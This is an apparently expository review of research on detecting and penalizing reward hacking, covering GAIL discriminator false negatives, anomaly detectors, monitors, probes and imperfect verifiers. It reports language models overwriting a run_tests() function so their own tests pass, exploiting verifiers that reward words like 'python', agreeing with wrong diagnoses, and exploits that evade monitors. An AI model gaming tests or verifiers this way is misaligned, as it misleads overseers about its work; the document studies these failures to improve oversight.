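|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging traffic, wrong weights | 7 of 10 | 81.0 | 81.0 | 76.2 |
| Merging traffic, only part of the road measured | 9 of 16 | 74.6 | 74.6 | 57.1 |
| Merging traffic, speed replaces commute time | 7 of 23 | 52.7 | 55.4 | 71.4 |
| Traffic bottleneck, wrong weights | 9 of 12 | 88.9 | 88.9 | 74.1 |
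| Pandemic, political cost ignored | 6 of 13 | 45.2 | 59.5 | 88.1 |

Every detector came close to guessing on at least one task. Pan and colleagues summarize false alarms with the F-1 score, which combines the share of problematic policies caught with the share of flags that are right. On the first task, the best F-1 score of all three detectors was 0.824, which a detector would get by flagging all ten policies. The best result was 0.923 on the pandemic task, the score a detector would get by catching all six problematic policies and wrongly flagging one of the seven acceptable ones.

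Some acceptable policies may have been better than the trusted policy, since its reward was not the highest possible. Pan and colleagues don't report whether any were, or how the detectors scored them, so the benchmark doesn't show whether the detectors would flag a genuine improvement.

In the pandemic task, the larger policies imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. They counted as problematic only because the true reward included the political harm of acting before the public saw a reason to. If the true reward had left out that harm, the same behaviour could have been a novel success, and it would have been just as far from the trusted policy.

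Researchers have since applied the idea to coding agents. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) gives a detector a group of attempts and varies the share that are benign. Comparing attempts within a group could mislead the detector if most of the attempts are reward hacks, because the benign ones are then unusual.

### Unusual reasons instead of unusual outputs

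Mechanistic anomaly detection, which Paul Christiano proposed in 2022, is a way to find outputs that a model produces through an unusual internal process. Developers first characterize what happens inside the model when it behaves well on trusted examples. They then check whether the same process accounts for a new output, and flag the output if it doesn't.

This method could avoid penalizing the robot for putting the book in the third slot. The robot might find an opening, line up the book and push it in, using the same internal steps as for the photographed slots. Holding the book up to the lens would probably depend on different internal steps, such as representing the camera's view. Likewise, a surprising theorem can follow from ordinary steps of reasoning. The method would be more likely to wrongly penalize a success that required a new way of thinking, and it could miss an exploit that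 the model found by ordinary planning.

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested simple anomaly detectors. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to answer correctly when a prompt named one group of characters, such as Alice, and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it named another, such as Bob. They trained the detectors on easy questions with Alice-like names, then tested whether the detectors could tell the two kinds of reasoning apart on harder questions with new names.

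No detector worked across all models and tasks. On addition, subtraction and multiplication, the best detector for each model reached an AUROC of 1.00. On questions about city populations, the best result was 0.99 for Mistral but 0.58 for Llama. Averaged over tasks, the best detectors that used only trusted examples scored 0.85 for Mistral and 0.76 for Llama. Different methods also tended to fail on the same tasks, so using several may not help much.

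The faulty rule sometimes gives the right answer, and Johnston and colleagues scored those cases separately. One of the better detectors for Mistral had an AUROC of 0.86 when Alice and Bob would give the same answer and 0.84 when they would differ, so it was about as good at flagging unusual reasoning behind a correct answer as behind a wrong one. The method is meant to do this, but during training it would penalize some correct answers. These detectors also measured how statistically unusual the model's activations were and did not build the fuller explanation that Christiano had in mind, so the results are little evidence of how well that would work.

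### What a flag is worth

If exploits are rare, most of the runs that even a good detector flags can be harmless. Suppose a policy produces 10,000 unusual runs, and 2% of them are exploits. A detector that catches 90% of the exploits and flags 5% of the harmless runs would flag 180 exploits and 490 harmless runs.

- Of the 200 exploits, it flags 180.
- Of the 9,800 harmless runs, it flags 490.

Only 180 of the 670 flags, or about 27%, are right. Under the earlier decision rule, penalizing every flagged run is worthwhile only if rewarding an exploit does more than about 2.7 times as much harm as suppressing a harmless run. If 30% of the unusual runs were exploits, about 89% of the same detector's flags would be right.

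A penalty in proportion to doubt would treat each run in the first set of flags as having a 27% chance of being an exploit and reduce its reward accordingly. Screening the flagged runs out would at least spare the 490 harmless ones a penalty. If people have time to check the flagged runs, they would need to judge only 670 runs instead of 10,000. Using the detector only to choose what to check also avoids training the policy against the detector's score, which Pan and colleagues warn would optimize the policy to get past it.

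### Does the penalty block new ideas?

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objects that a penalty on unfamiliar behaviour would also stop an AI from coming up with new ideas and unconventional solutions. One reply is that the penalty should depend on uncertainty about an outcome's value rather than on its unfamiliarity. A Bayesian reward model could do this by subtracting several standard deviations from its estimate, and the penalty would shrink as evidence reduced the uncertainty.

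Suppose the bookshelf robot's reward model estimates that a photographed slot is worth 0.8, with a standard deviation of 0.02, and that the third slot is worth 0.9, with a standard deviation of 0.3. Subtracting two standard deviations gives 0.76 and 0.30, so the robot avoids the third slot. Now suppose people check some placements there, and each check measures the slot's worth with a standard deviation of 0.3. After n checks, the uncertainty falls to 0.3/√(n + 1). If the estimate stays at 0.9, the third slot overtakes the photographed one after 18 checks, or after 56 if the penalty is five standard deviations. A penalty based on distance from the original photographs would not shrink as people checked more placements.

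Byrnes's objection is therefore strong against a fixed distance, although "stop" overstates the effect of penalties that a high enough reward can outweigh. The policies in Laidlaw and colleagues' simulations improved on the trusted one, sometimes achieving most of the possible improvement.

The reply works only if the estimate of uncertainty is good. Hahami and colleagues point out that a standard reward model doesn't provide one, and that the usual training labels don't distinguish a 51% preference from a 99% preference. An exploit that the model overrates with low estimated uncertainty gets almost no penalty. A Bayesian approach doesn't guarantee caution either, since in one standard formulation, averaging over uncertainty gives a reward of μ + σ²/(2β), which makes doubtful answers more attractive. The minus sign in the penalty comes from a separate decision to guard against the worst case.

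There also has to be a way to reduce the uncertainty. A robot that avoids the third slot produces no placements there for people to check. It needs a separate incentive to safely investigate promising but doubtful options, which a single penalized reward doesn't provide.

Cohen and colleagues propose a system that considers every plausible model of what a trusted person would do and gives each action the lowest probability that any of the models gives it. If three models give an action probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.001, the system uses 0.001. When the models disagree, these lowest probabilities add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the system asks a person for help. In theory, the requests become rare as the system learns, but nobody has found a practical way to build the system. It would also rule out any action that the trusted person would certainly never take,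 however good the action was. Cohen and colleagues concede that staying this close to human behaviour could limit a superhuman system, so Byrnes's objection still applies on this point.

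## Does the contest correct itself once the policy succeeds?

A defender of the presumption can argue that its wrong labels eventually stop mattering. Once the policy's successes look like the reference examples, the ideal discriminator scores them all 0.5, so they all earn the same reward. Xu and Denil, however, expect the reward to get worse just as the policy gets good. Experiments can settle much of this disagreement, because researchers can remove the wrong labels in a simulator and measure what changes.

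Even in theory, GAIL as first published doesn't settle at the point where the policy matches the demonstrator and D is 0.5 everywhere. It gives the policy a small bonus for varying its actions, so that it keeps exploring. *C-GAIL* (Luo, Pearce and colleagues, 2024) proved that this bonus would make even a policy that started exactly at that point drift away, even with unlimited data. This is a minor objection, because the proof doesn't establish how far the policy would drift, and the drift has nothing to do with wrong labels. *C-GAIL* also added a term that pulls D toward 0.5, which made training faster and steadier on simulated movement tasks.

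### Recognizing the source instead of the success

The larger problem is that a real discriminator trains on a limited number of examples and receives far more detail than the task requires. Suppose someone photographed the eighty shelved books in the afternoon, and the robot practises at night under a lamp. The discriminator can then identify every photograph by the light on the wall, whatever the robot does with the book.

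How much the discriminator can gain from the lamplight depends on η. Suppose it uses only the book's position, and the robot's successes have the same distribution as the photographs. With equal weight on the two classes, its lowest possible loss is

log(1 + η) + η · log((1 + η)/η).

This is 0.10 at η = 0.02, 0.95 at η = 0.5 and 1.39 at η = 1. A discriminator that also uses the lamplight can bring the loss close to 0. The lamplight can therefore lower the loss by at most 0.10 when the robot rarely succeeds, but by up to 1.39 once every attempt succeeds. As the policy improves, training pushes the discriminator harder toward irrelevant details. If the discriminator relies on them completely, the robot's successes and failures both receive almost no reward.

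*Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* (2025) tested how easily a discriminator can distinguish a policy's motions from the demonstrations. A simulated humanoid learned to walk from 74 motion clips. The researchers froze the policy at three points in training and retrained the discriminator each time. It reached 100% accuracy within 75 updates, and its scores for the policy's motions fell rapidly to zero. However, the last of these points came after only 5 million of the 60 million samples in a full run, so the policy may still have walked badly. It is also unclear, according to the paper, why adversarial methods work as well as they do. One possible reason is that the policy normally keeps changing, which prevents the discriminator from separating the two kinds of motion perfectly.

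Other researchers have found the same kind of memorizing that Xu and Denil detected using held-out demonstrations. In image generation, *Training Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (2020) found that as a discriminator overfits, it scores held-out real images more and more like generated ones. *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Żołna, Reed and colleagues, 2019) found the same with a simulated robot arm. People recorded 100 demonstrations of lifting a red block, with a green and a blue block also on the table. The discriminator's scores for these demonstrations approached 1, but it scored 25 held-out demonstrations below 0.5, as if the robot had produced them.

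That discriminator had memorized where the blocks started in all 100 demonstrations. When the researchers started the robot's practice episodes from those same layouts, the policy did much better. General techniques against overfitting can't fully solve this, because the discriminator has to use the red block's position to judge the lift while ignoring the positions of the other two blocks.

### Removing the successes from the negatives

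*Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning* measured the harm from the wrong labels directly. Its agents follow written instructions in a small grid world called BabyAI and see only the seven-by-seven block of cells in front of them. In GoToLocal, an instruction might be "go to the yellow key". PickupLoc instructions also include the object's location, as in "pick up a box in front of you". In PutNextLocal, the agent must put one object next to another. The discriminator takes the instruction and the whole episode as input, and the agent receives its reward at the end.

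The test, called oracle filtering, uses the simulator's true reward to find the agent's successful episodes and remove them from the negative examples. The agent never receives the true reward, so any improvement must come from the change to the discriminator's training data.

The table shows the percentage of successful episodes, averaged over three runs. "Copying" means training the policy to predict the demonstrator's actions, without practice or a discriminator. The full set for each task has just enough demonstrations for copying to pass 99% success. The last column shows results for the paper's own remedy, which doesn't use the true reward.

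| Task | Demonstrations (approx.) | Copying | GAIL | Oracle filtering | Paper's remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoToLocal | 2,000 (1/64) | 67.3 | 52.3 | 99.5 | 98.9 |
| | 16,000 (1/8) | 90.8 | 86.6 | 99.5 | 99.7 |
| | 125,000 (all) | 99.9 | 98.7 | 99.7 | 99.8 |
| PickupLoc | 5,500 (1/64) | 65.2 | 60.4 | 98.2 | 96.5 |
| | 44,000 (1/8) | 95.9 | 90.4 | 99.5 | 99.2 |
| | 354,000 (all) | 100.0 | 98.2 | 99.5 | 99.3 |
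| PutNextLocal | 3,900 (1/64) | 26.8 | 26.9 | 66.7 | 98.2 |
| | 31,000 (1/8) | 77.9 | 80.8 | 93.1 | 99.6 |
| | 250,000 (all) | 99.9 | 94.9 | 97.4 | 99.3 |

With the smallest sets of demonstrations, the wrong labels lowered GAIL's performance by 38 to 47 percentage points. This removed the whole benefit of practice, since GAIL did no better than copying. With the full sets, the drop was 1 to 2.5 points. So in these tasks the contest comes close to correcting itself, but it needs more than 100,000 demonstrations to do so.

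The paper defines solving a task as succeeding more than 99% of the time, and says that filtering solved every task with an eighth of the demonstrations. However, it reports success rates on PutNextLocal of 93.1% with that many demonstrations and 97.4% with the full set. Wrong labels therefore explain only part of the failure on the hardest task. Even with filtering, every positive example comes from a demonstrator and every negative example from the agent, so the discriminator can still use irrelevant differences to tell them apart.

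The harm occurred even when the only instruction was to go to a red ball. With the smallest set, GAIL succeeded 78.5% of the time, and filtering raised this to 99.7%. With the full set, it succeeded 99.4% of the time without filtering and 99.8% with it.

### Pairing an episode with the wrong instruction

Outside a simulator, the true reward isn't available for filtering. The paper's remedy, fake conditioning, makes negative examples that are almost certainly labelled correctly. Suppose the agent is told "go to the yellow key" and reaches the key. The method replaces the instruction with another, such as "go to the red ball", and gives the pair to the discriminator as a failure, since the agent went to the key and not the ball.

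The discriminator can then separate the two classes by checking whether the behaviour matches the instruction, however good the agent becomes. In the earlier calculation, this means that using irrelevant details never reduces the loss much.

This creates two problems. If the false instruction names an object that isn't in the room, the discriminator can reject the pair regardless of what the agent did. The discriminator also no longer trains on the agent's episodes with their real instructions, so it may reward some of them too highly. The paper therefore adds a second discriminator, which detects finished episodes. Its positive examples are complete demonstrations, and its negative examples are the same demonstrations cut off before the end. The agent's reward is the average of the two discriminators' rewards.

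The paper also reports experiments with false instructions on the demonstrations instead of the agent's episodes, and with an added ordinary discriminator that compares agent and demonstrator without using the instruction. The table gives success percentages on PutNextLocal.

| Episodes paired with false instructions | Added discriminator | 1/64 of demonstrations | 1/8 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
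| Agent's | None | 91.4 | 99.1 | 99.1 |
| Agent's | Finished episodes | 98.2 | 99.6 | 99.3 |
| Agent's | Ordinary | 59.4 | 98.9 | 99.5 |
| Demonstrator's | None | 91.0 | 97.9 | 53.1 |
| Demonstrator's | Finished episodes | 96.9 | 99.0 | 99.6 |

Adding the ordinary discriminator reintroduces the presumption of failure, because it treats every episode by the agent as a negative. This lowered success by 32 points when there were few demonstrations, but made almost no difference when there were more. The filtering experiment showed the same pattern, which makes it more likely that wrong labels caused the drop.

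The 53.1% result illustrates the opposite danger. In that version, the discriminator never trained on anything the agent did, and the agent may have exploited it, according to the paper. Plain GAIL reached 94.9% with the same demonstrations. Oddly, the collapse came with the largest set, and with only three runs, one or two bad ones could account for it. Still, the presumption is meant to prevent such exploitation, and here removing the agent's states from the training data may have done more harm than mislabelling them. The detector of finished episodes raised the result to 99.6%, also without using the agent's episodes, so well-chosen negatives from the demonstrations can sometimes protect against exploitation instead.

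Fake conditioning needs several goals, and a robot that only shelves one book has no other instruction to attach to its attempts. The paper's workaround for the red-ball task was to train an agent on the wider GoToLocal task and test it on red balls. With the smallest set, the agent succeeded 98.9% of the time. The bookshelf robot's developers would have to collect examples of other tasks, such as putting the book on a table or in a box.

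The results also depend on the agent ending each episode itself, by choosing a "done" action. When every episode ran to its time limit, success on PutNextLocal with an eighth of the demonstrations fell from 99.6% to 15.9%. According to the paper, shorter episodes help because they give the agent more varied practice.

### Ending episodes early and comparing the first frames

*Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* offers two remedies that work with a single goal. The first is actor early stopping, in which the robot starts a new episode soon after it begins to succeed. Successful states then remain common in the demonstrations but rare among the negatives, which keeps η low in the pool.

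Without the true reward, the method has to estimate when the robot is succeeding. It ends an episode when D's score stays above the episode's running median for ten consecutive steps. An exploit that scores highly would also end the episode, so this rule, like AGILE's, could keep some exploits out of the negatives.

Żołna and colleagues compared this rule with stopping after 50 steps and with stopping on the true reward. The tasks were lifting a block, putting it in a box and stacking it on another. Stopping on the true reward worked best, which supports the view that the robot's successes were spoiling the discriminator. But this comparison is a less precise test than oracle filtering, because ending an episode also changes what the robot practises. The robot still reached human performance on all three tasks when episodes stopped on D. A fixed number of steps could work well, but the best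 number differed between tasks.

The second remedy targets the irrelevant details themselves. It uses two constraining sets, one of demonstration images and one of robot images, which developers choose so that only irrelevant details distinguish them. The simplest choice is the first ten frames of every episode, before anyone has done much. An ordinary discriminator minimizes the cross-entropy loss L. The modified one, TRAIL, minimizes

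L(all images) − L(constraining sets),

and drops the second term whenever its accuracy on the constraining sets is below one half. If the discriminator can recognize the source from the first frames, the subtracted term trains it to stop doing so.

In the bookshelf example, the lamplight is already visible in the first frame, so TRAIL would discourage the discriminator from using it. TRAIL would miss a difference that appears only later, such as a person pausing before letting go of the book. Using more frames doesn't solve this. On two tasks, 1 to 20 frames worked well, but performance declined beyond that, presumably because later frames contain behaviour that the discriminator should evaluate.

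TRAIL reached the demonstrators' level at lifting, stacking blocks, stacking a banana and inserting a block. Plain GAIL failed on these tasks. GAIL with early stopping did worse than TRAIL on all of them and made no progress on insertion. TRAIL also worked when the gripper had a different colour in the demonstrations.

The clearest comparison is between the task with and without the two extra blocks on the table. An episode could earn up to 200 points. Without the extra blocks, GAIL with early stopping scored about 165 points and TRAIL about 155. With them, GAIL fell to about 30, while TRAIL scored about 180. Both methods trained on randomly altered images, and without these alterations TRAIL scored only about 10 points with the extra blocks present. Constraining sets therefore don't replace ordinary protection against overfitting.

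To test what happens when the discriminator always identifies a frame's source, Żołna and colleagues gave every demonstration frame a reward of 1 and every robot frame a reward of 0. The robot could still learn something because its training data included the demonstrations. It earned about half as much as with TRAIL on plain lifting, and fewer than 5 points with the extra blocks.

### When the cost is large and when it is small

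Wrong labels do the most harm when the policy is already capable, there are few examples relative to the variety of situations, and the inputs contain enough detail to identify individual examples. Two thousand demonstrations were too few for GoToLocal, which has many rooms and instructions, but 11 per task were enough for the four easy walking and running tasks on which Orsini and colleagues needed little or no regularization. The discriminators for those tasks received joint measurements instead of images, and the demonstrations came from another trained policy. Discriminators overfit human demonstrations more easily, and smaller discriminators worked better with them.

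Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025), in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, provide evidence of a discriminator that stays near 0.5. They used ten demonstrations in a small version of the arcade game Space Invaders and measured log(D/(1 − D)) on the state-action pairs that the policy visited. Most values lay between −1 and 0, meaning D was between 0.27 and 0.5 and rewards were between 0.31 and 0.69. The discriminator clearly wasn't rejecting everything the policy did. However, it was protected against overfitting, and the measurements mix good and bad play, so they don't show how it scored successes alone.

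A discriminator that rejects everything the policy produces isn't always the main obstacle. In *TAD*, Zhu and Wang (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter robot policy to imitate a stronger one that could place objects on a plate. Before this training, the policy succeeded in 26.2% of trials. The first discriminator was about 99.8% accurate, so it must have attributed nearly all the states in the policy's successful attempts to the policy rather than to the stronger one. The policy's success rate stayed at about 25%.

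Weakening the discriminator didn't help, and neither did restricting its input to eight joint positions. Success rose to 68.8% only after Zhu and Wang increased the policy's learning rate 25-fold, and to 76.6% when they later trained longer with four passes over each batch. They didn't try the first discriminator at the higher learning rate, so the experiments don't show how much its near-perfect accuracy would have mattered at that rate.

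Ending the contest once the policy becomes capable is a risky remedy. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, a language model trained against a frozen discriminator began reward hacking after about 300 steps, with answers of up to 1,300 tokens. A discriminator that kept training on the model's new answers prevented this for thousands of steps. New exploits can appear late in training, when many of the automatic labels are already wrong.

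Another adjustment, which takes less computation, is to keep older negatives in the pool. In *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026) took half of each batch's negatives from the language model's earlier answers. This improved results by 1 to 2 percentage points over using only new answers, with no extra discriminator training. They attribute the gain to a steadier reward. Earlier answers are probably also worse on average, so fewer of them would be wrongly labeled as failures, but the experiments don't separate the two explanations. Orsini and colleagues likewise found that discriminators for robot control did best with the largest possible store of past negatives.

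Better labels may not be enough if the reward still contains too little information about the task. Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. Its accuracy on a competition test was 24.2% before training, 27.5% after training with a discriminator's score as the reward, and 65.0% after training with a reward based on checking each answer against a list of criteria. The stronger teacher model wrote the criteria and checked the answers. Because this reward contained much more than corrected labels, the comparison can't show how much of the gap came from false negatives.

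The risk of memorizing is greatest when a developer has few reference examples, say eighty photographs, and can least spare any to hold out as a check. *Training Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* describes a method that needs no held-out images. The method tracks the share of training images that the discriminator scores as real, and alters the images more strongly when that share gets too high.

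## What does a wrong penalty cost a language model?

In the BabyAI experiments, wrong labels lowered success by up to 47 percentage points, but nobody measured the effect of letting an exploit through. Researchers can measure both effects by giving a language model a task with a known loophole and adding a monitor, which checks the model's answers for exploits during training. The monitor can mark an honest answer as an exploit, called a false flag, or it can miss an exploit. A false flag on a correct answer is a false negative in the earlier sense, and a missed exploit is a false positive. Monitors also raise false flags on honest attempts that failed.

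### A coding task with a loophole

In *Steering RL Training*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2025) trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on 992 programming problems. A correct program earned 3 points, and properly formatted code earned another 0.5. According to the prompt, a function called run_tests() would check the program. The model could replace the real tests by writing its own function with that name, but this wasn't in the prompt.

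The researchers counted an answer as an exploit if it passed the model's own tests but failed the real ones. Before training, the model exploited the loophole, or tried to, in 0.09% of its answers. In every run without a monitor, exploits outnumbered correct answers within about 100 training steps. By the end of training, 79% of answers were exploits, and another 14% solved the problem but replaced the tests anyway.

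They then tried four kinds of monitor:

- a perfect monitor, which had access to the real test results
- the same monitor with 10% or 30% of its verdicts flipped at random
- a probe, which is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations
- a judge, the language model Claude Haiku 4.5, which read each answer

Each monitor either subtracted 3 points from the answers it flagged (penalty) or left them out of the training update (screening). The researchers ran every combination three times and tested the resulting models on problems without the loophole. They also trained a clean baseline on a version of the task without the loophole.

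With the perfect monitor, exploits fell to about 0% under the penalty and 0.9% under screening. Both groups of models also became better programmers than the clean baseline. The researchers did not expect this and can't explain it, but it shows that penalties need not harm learning when they fall only on exploits. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports a similar result for a 7-billion-parameter model. Penalizing only the answers that were actually exploits kept exploits below 20% of answers, while performance on the real task kept improving.

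Models trained with less accurate monitors ended up worse at coding. The correlation between a monitor's accuracy and the model's final coding performance was 0.83 under screening and 0.75 under penalties. At equal monitor accuracy, models trained with screening solved 2.3 percentage points more problems than models trained with penalties (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 4.3). But exploits rose above 20% of answers in four of the 15 screening runs and only one of the 15 penalty runs. Some monitors became less accurate during the runs in which exploits spread.

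The judge is the clearest example of a monitor that flags too much. It caught 85–95% of exploits, but only about half of its verdicts were right. If 10% of the answers had been exploits, a judge with that accuracy would have flagged more than half of the honest answers, and about 84% of its flags would have been wrong. Under the earlier decision rule, penalizing every flagged answer would be worthwhile only if a missed exploit did more than five times as much harm as a false flag. Using the judge as a penalty gave some protection against exploits, but the model learned much less about programming. Using it as a screen also damaged learning, and two of the three runs still ended in exploits.

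Flipping verdicts at random creates both false flags and missed exploits, so these results don't isolate the harm from false flags. The proportion of each error varies by run. In runs where exploits stayed rare, nearly all the flipped verdicts must have been false flags, so false flags probably caused most of the lost performance. An experiment that added only one kind of error would measure its harm separately.

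### One penalty for the whole answer

A false flag can do more damage under a penalty than under screening because of how the training algorithm assigns credit. *Steering RL Training* used group relative policy optimization (GRPO) and sampled 16 answers to each problem. GRPO calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward, then dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes every word of an answer more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

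Suppose four of the 16 answers are correct and earn 3.5 points each, while the other 12 are honest failures and earn 0.5 each. The table shows how an answer's advantage changes if the monitor falsely flags only that answer.

| Answer | No flag | Flagged, penalty | Flagged, screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1.73 | −0.48 | 0 |
| Honest failure | −0.58 | −2.25 | 0 |

With the penalty, the model learns to avoid a correct answer, and it learns to avoid the honest failure even more strongly. The failed program may contain a sensible algorithm and a single mistake in the last line, but all of it receives an advantage of −2.25, the largest in magnitude of any answer in the group.

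Many of these errors cancel out over thousands of answers. Code that replaces the tests appears much more often in flagged answers than in unflagged ones, while an ordinary loop appears in both. Training can therefore still distinguish the exploit from ordinary code, but the difference becomes harder to detect as the monitor's accuracy falls. The researchers suspect that at 70% accuracy, some of the penalty begins to fall on parts of the program unrelated to the exploit. Rewards for individual words might help, but they would require a monitor that can locate an exploit within an answer.

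Even when the label is right, a penalty can make correct words less likely. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) describes two nearly identical answers to a question about a rugby team. The correct one ended with "North Queensland Cowboys" and the wrong one with "North Queensland". The negative advantage on the wrong answer also made almost everything in the correct one less likely. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) uses the term "lazy likelihood displacement" for the general effect, in which correct answers end up less likely after training than before, or only marginally more likely.

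Screening avoids this harm, but each answer it removes shrinks the batch, so any exploit that gets through has more influence on the update. In one run, the monitor removed more than half of the answers, and exploits came to dominate the rest.

### False flags also weaken deterrence

A penalty discourages exploits only if an honest attempt earns more on average. Suppose the monitor catches a share q of exploits and falsely flags a share f of honest answers, the penalty is P, and the model solves a share s of the problems. In this task, an exploit then earns 3.5 − qP on average, and an honest attempt earns 0.5 + 3s − fP. Honesty pays better when

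(q − f) · P > 3 · (1 − s).

False flags appear on the left because they reduce the reward for honesty. With a penalty of 3 and 10% of verdicts flipped, q is 0.9 and f is 0.1, so the model must solve more than 20% of the problems for honesty to be the better strategy. That was roughly its success rate on the training problems at the start. In one of the three runs in this setting, the model switched to exploits, which earned about 0.8 points on average, compared with 0.5 for an unflagged honest failure. The researchers suggest that a penalty of 4 would have prevented this, but warn that it would also make every false flag more harmful.

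With 30% of verdicts flipped and a success rate of 20%, the penalty would have to exceed 6. With 50% flipped, q equals f, so no penalty is large enough. But the formula describes only the incentive. To learn an exploit, the model still has to discover it and repeat it often enough. With 30% flipped and a penalty of only 3, exploits stayed at or below 20% in all three runs.

### When it helps to flag too much

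*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) repeated the coding experiments with ten runs per setting and twice as many training steps. This time, screening with perfect labels failed in four of the ten runs. The monitor removed every exploit, but the definition of an exploit excluded programs that replaced the tests and also solved the problem. Those programs counted as correct, so they stayed in the training data and earned full reward. The model kept learning to replace the tests, which led to exploits.

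A monitor that also flagged those programs would have been less accurate by this definition but more useful. The same reasoning may explain a result in *Steering RL Training*, where a penalty based on the probe eliminated exploits although the probe was only 80% accurate. The monitor with 10% of its verdicts flipped was more accurate, but exploits averaged 15% under its penalty. The probe's "errors" may have fallen on early signs of exploits, while the monitor's flipped verdicts were random.

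Wong and colleagues therefore recommend setting monitors to catch nearly all exploits, even if that means many false flags. They tested this on a medical chat task in which the model earned half credit for agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis. They made the monitor more sensitive, used easier training problems, and either screened with a probe or penalized with a stronger judge. Both versions cut the rate of agreement with wrong diagnoses by more than 22 percentage points. Medical performance fell by 1.2 points with the probe and did not fall with the judge. In a third task, writing biographies, the probe version reduced exploits by only 9 points, so a sensitive setting doesn't make up for a weak monitor.

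Too many false flags can also harm training. Some of the coding runs used a penalty proportional to the monitor's suspicion score. At the heaviest weight, the average penalty was close to the full reward for a correct program, and in 40% of those runs the model stopped trying to solve the problems. Training favoured worthless programs that the monitor did not flag, because they received a higher reward than honest attempts that failed and were flagged.

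In another run with a very sensitive probe, exploits never appeared. The probe initially flagged about 60% of the answers, all of them falsely. By the end it flagged almost none, but it had also become much worse at recognizing real exploits. Many false flags can therefore damage the monitor as well as the model.

Missed exploits cause a different problem. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026), policies penalized only for exploits that a monitor could detect still had a high rate of exploits that it couldn't detect.

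### Random errors and systematic errors

Randomly flipped verdicts have no pattern, so a policy can't learn to cause or avoid them. Real monitors and verifiers make systematic errors that depend on the answer's content. Wong and colleagues found that their probe and judge protected less well than randomly flipped monitors of similar or lower accuracy.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) directly compared wrong rejections with wrong acceptances. They trained two language models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, to add and subtract long decimal numbers. A program can check the answers exactly, so they could add one chosen error at a time to an otherwise perfect verifier. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on new problems after 500 training steps.

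| Verifier | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| Perfect | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common formula mark | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Rejects correct answers that lack that mark | 85.1 | 84.6 |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the truth | 69.2 | 54.3 |
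| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Systematically accepting wrong answers did far more damage than systematically rejecting correct ones. The policy moves toward whatever earns reward. If the verifier rejects one way of writing a correct answer, the policy can switch to another and go on learning arithmetic, but if the verifier accepts a kind of wrong answer, the policy can produce that kind every time. Once the verifier accepts everything, all the answers in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero, and learning stops.

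The "python" runs ended worse than they began because, along with the word, the policy learned to write imitation computer code and make up its output. With "Certainly", it mostly continued to reason correctly after the opening word. Egashira and colleagues tested 51 three-word phrases and found that training tended to collapse when a phrase was common at the start and usually accompanied wrong answers. Rare phrases that usually accompanied wrong answers did little harm, because the policy stopped using them before it could exploit them.

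Catching only some exploits can be enough to prevent the rest. When the verifier accepted wrong "python" answers only half the time, the policy no longer exploited the error, and training went almost as well as with a perfect verifier. Using the perfect verifier on one step in ten also largely repaired the runs that had levelled off, while the "python" runs needed it on every second step.

When the errors were random, rejecting half of the correct answers lowered OLMo's score by 13.5 percentage points, more than twice the drop from accepting half of the wrong ones. The table therefore doesn't support a general rule that wrong rejections are less harmful. Egashira and colleagues describe the effect of random errors as a delay, but OLMo hadn't caught up after 500 steps.

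Evidence from a coding task is also inconclusive. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), a policy trained with a 4-billion-parameter verifier reached a peak score of 0.704, against 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter one. The smaller verifier accepted slightly more of the correct programs but also accepted more wrong ones. That fits the view that wrong acceptances matter more than wrong rejections, but there was only one run per verifier, and the paper does not draw this conclusion.

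### When wrong rejections stop learning

A systematic rejection delays learning but doesn't prevent it if the policy has another way to succeed. Egashira and colleagues tested an extreme case, a verifier that rejected every answer in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to confuse the program that identified the language. Both then learned the arithmetic, but later than usual. If a verifier instead rejects every answer in some subject, the policy gets no useful signal on that subject and can't improve at it.

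The bookshelf robot can still use the two photographed slots, so wrongly rejecting the third may barely lower its success rate. But when a method systematically rejects one kind of success, the policy learns to stop producing it, and a test that only counts successes doesn't detect the change. Qwen's Chinese answers, for example, counted as correct, although a user who asked in English would have wanted English.

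Wrong rejections also do more harm where successes are rare. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on verifier errors, cites a verifier that wrongly rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems, but only 0.6% to the easiest quarter. If only one of 16 answers to a hard problem is correct and the verifier rejects it, all 16 get the same reward and the policy learns nothing from the problem. At a 49% error rate, this would happen about half the time. If eight answers were correct and the errors were independent, the verifier would reject all eight only 0.3% of the time at the same error rate. An average error rate, or one measured on easy problems, can therefore make wrong rejections look much less serious than they are on problems the policy can barely solve.

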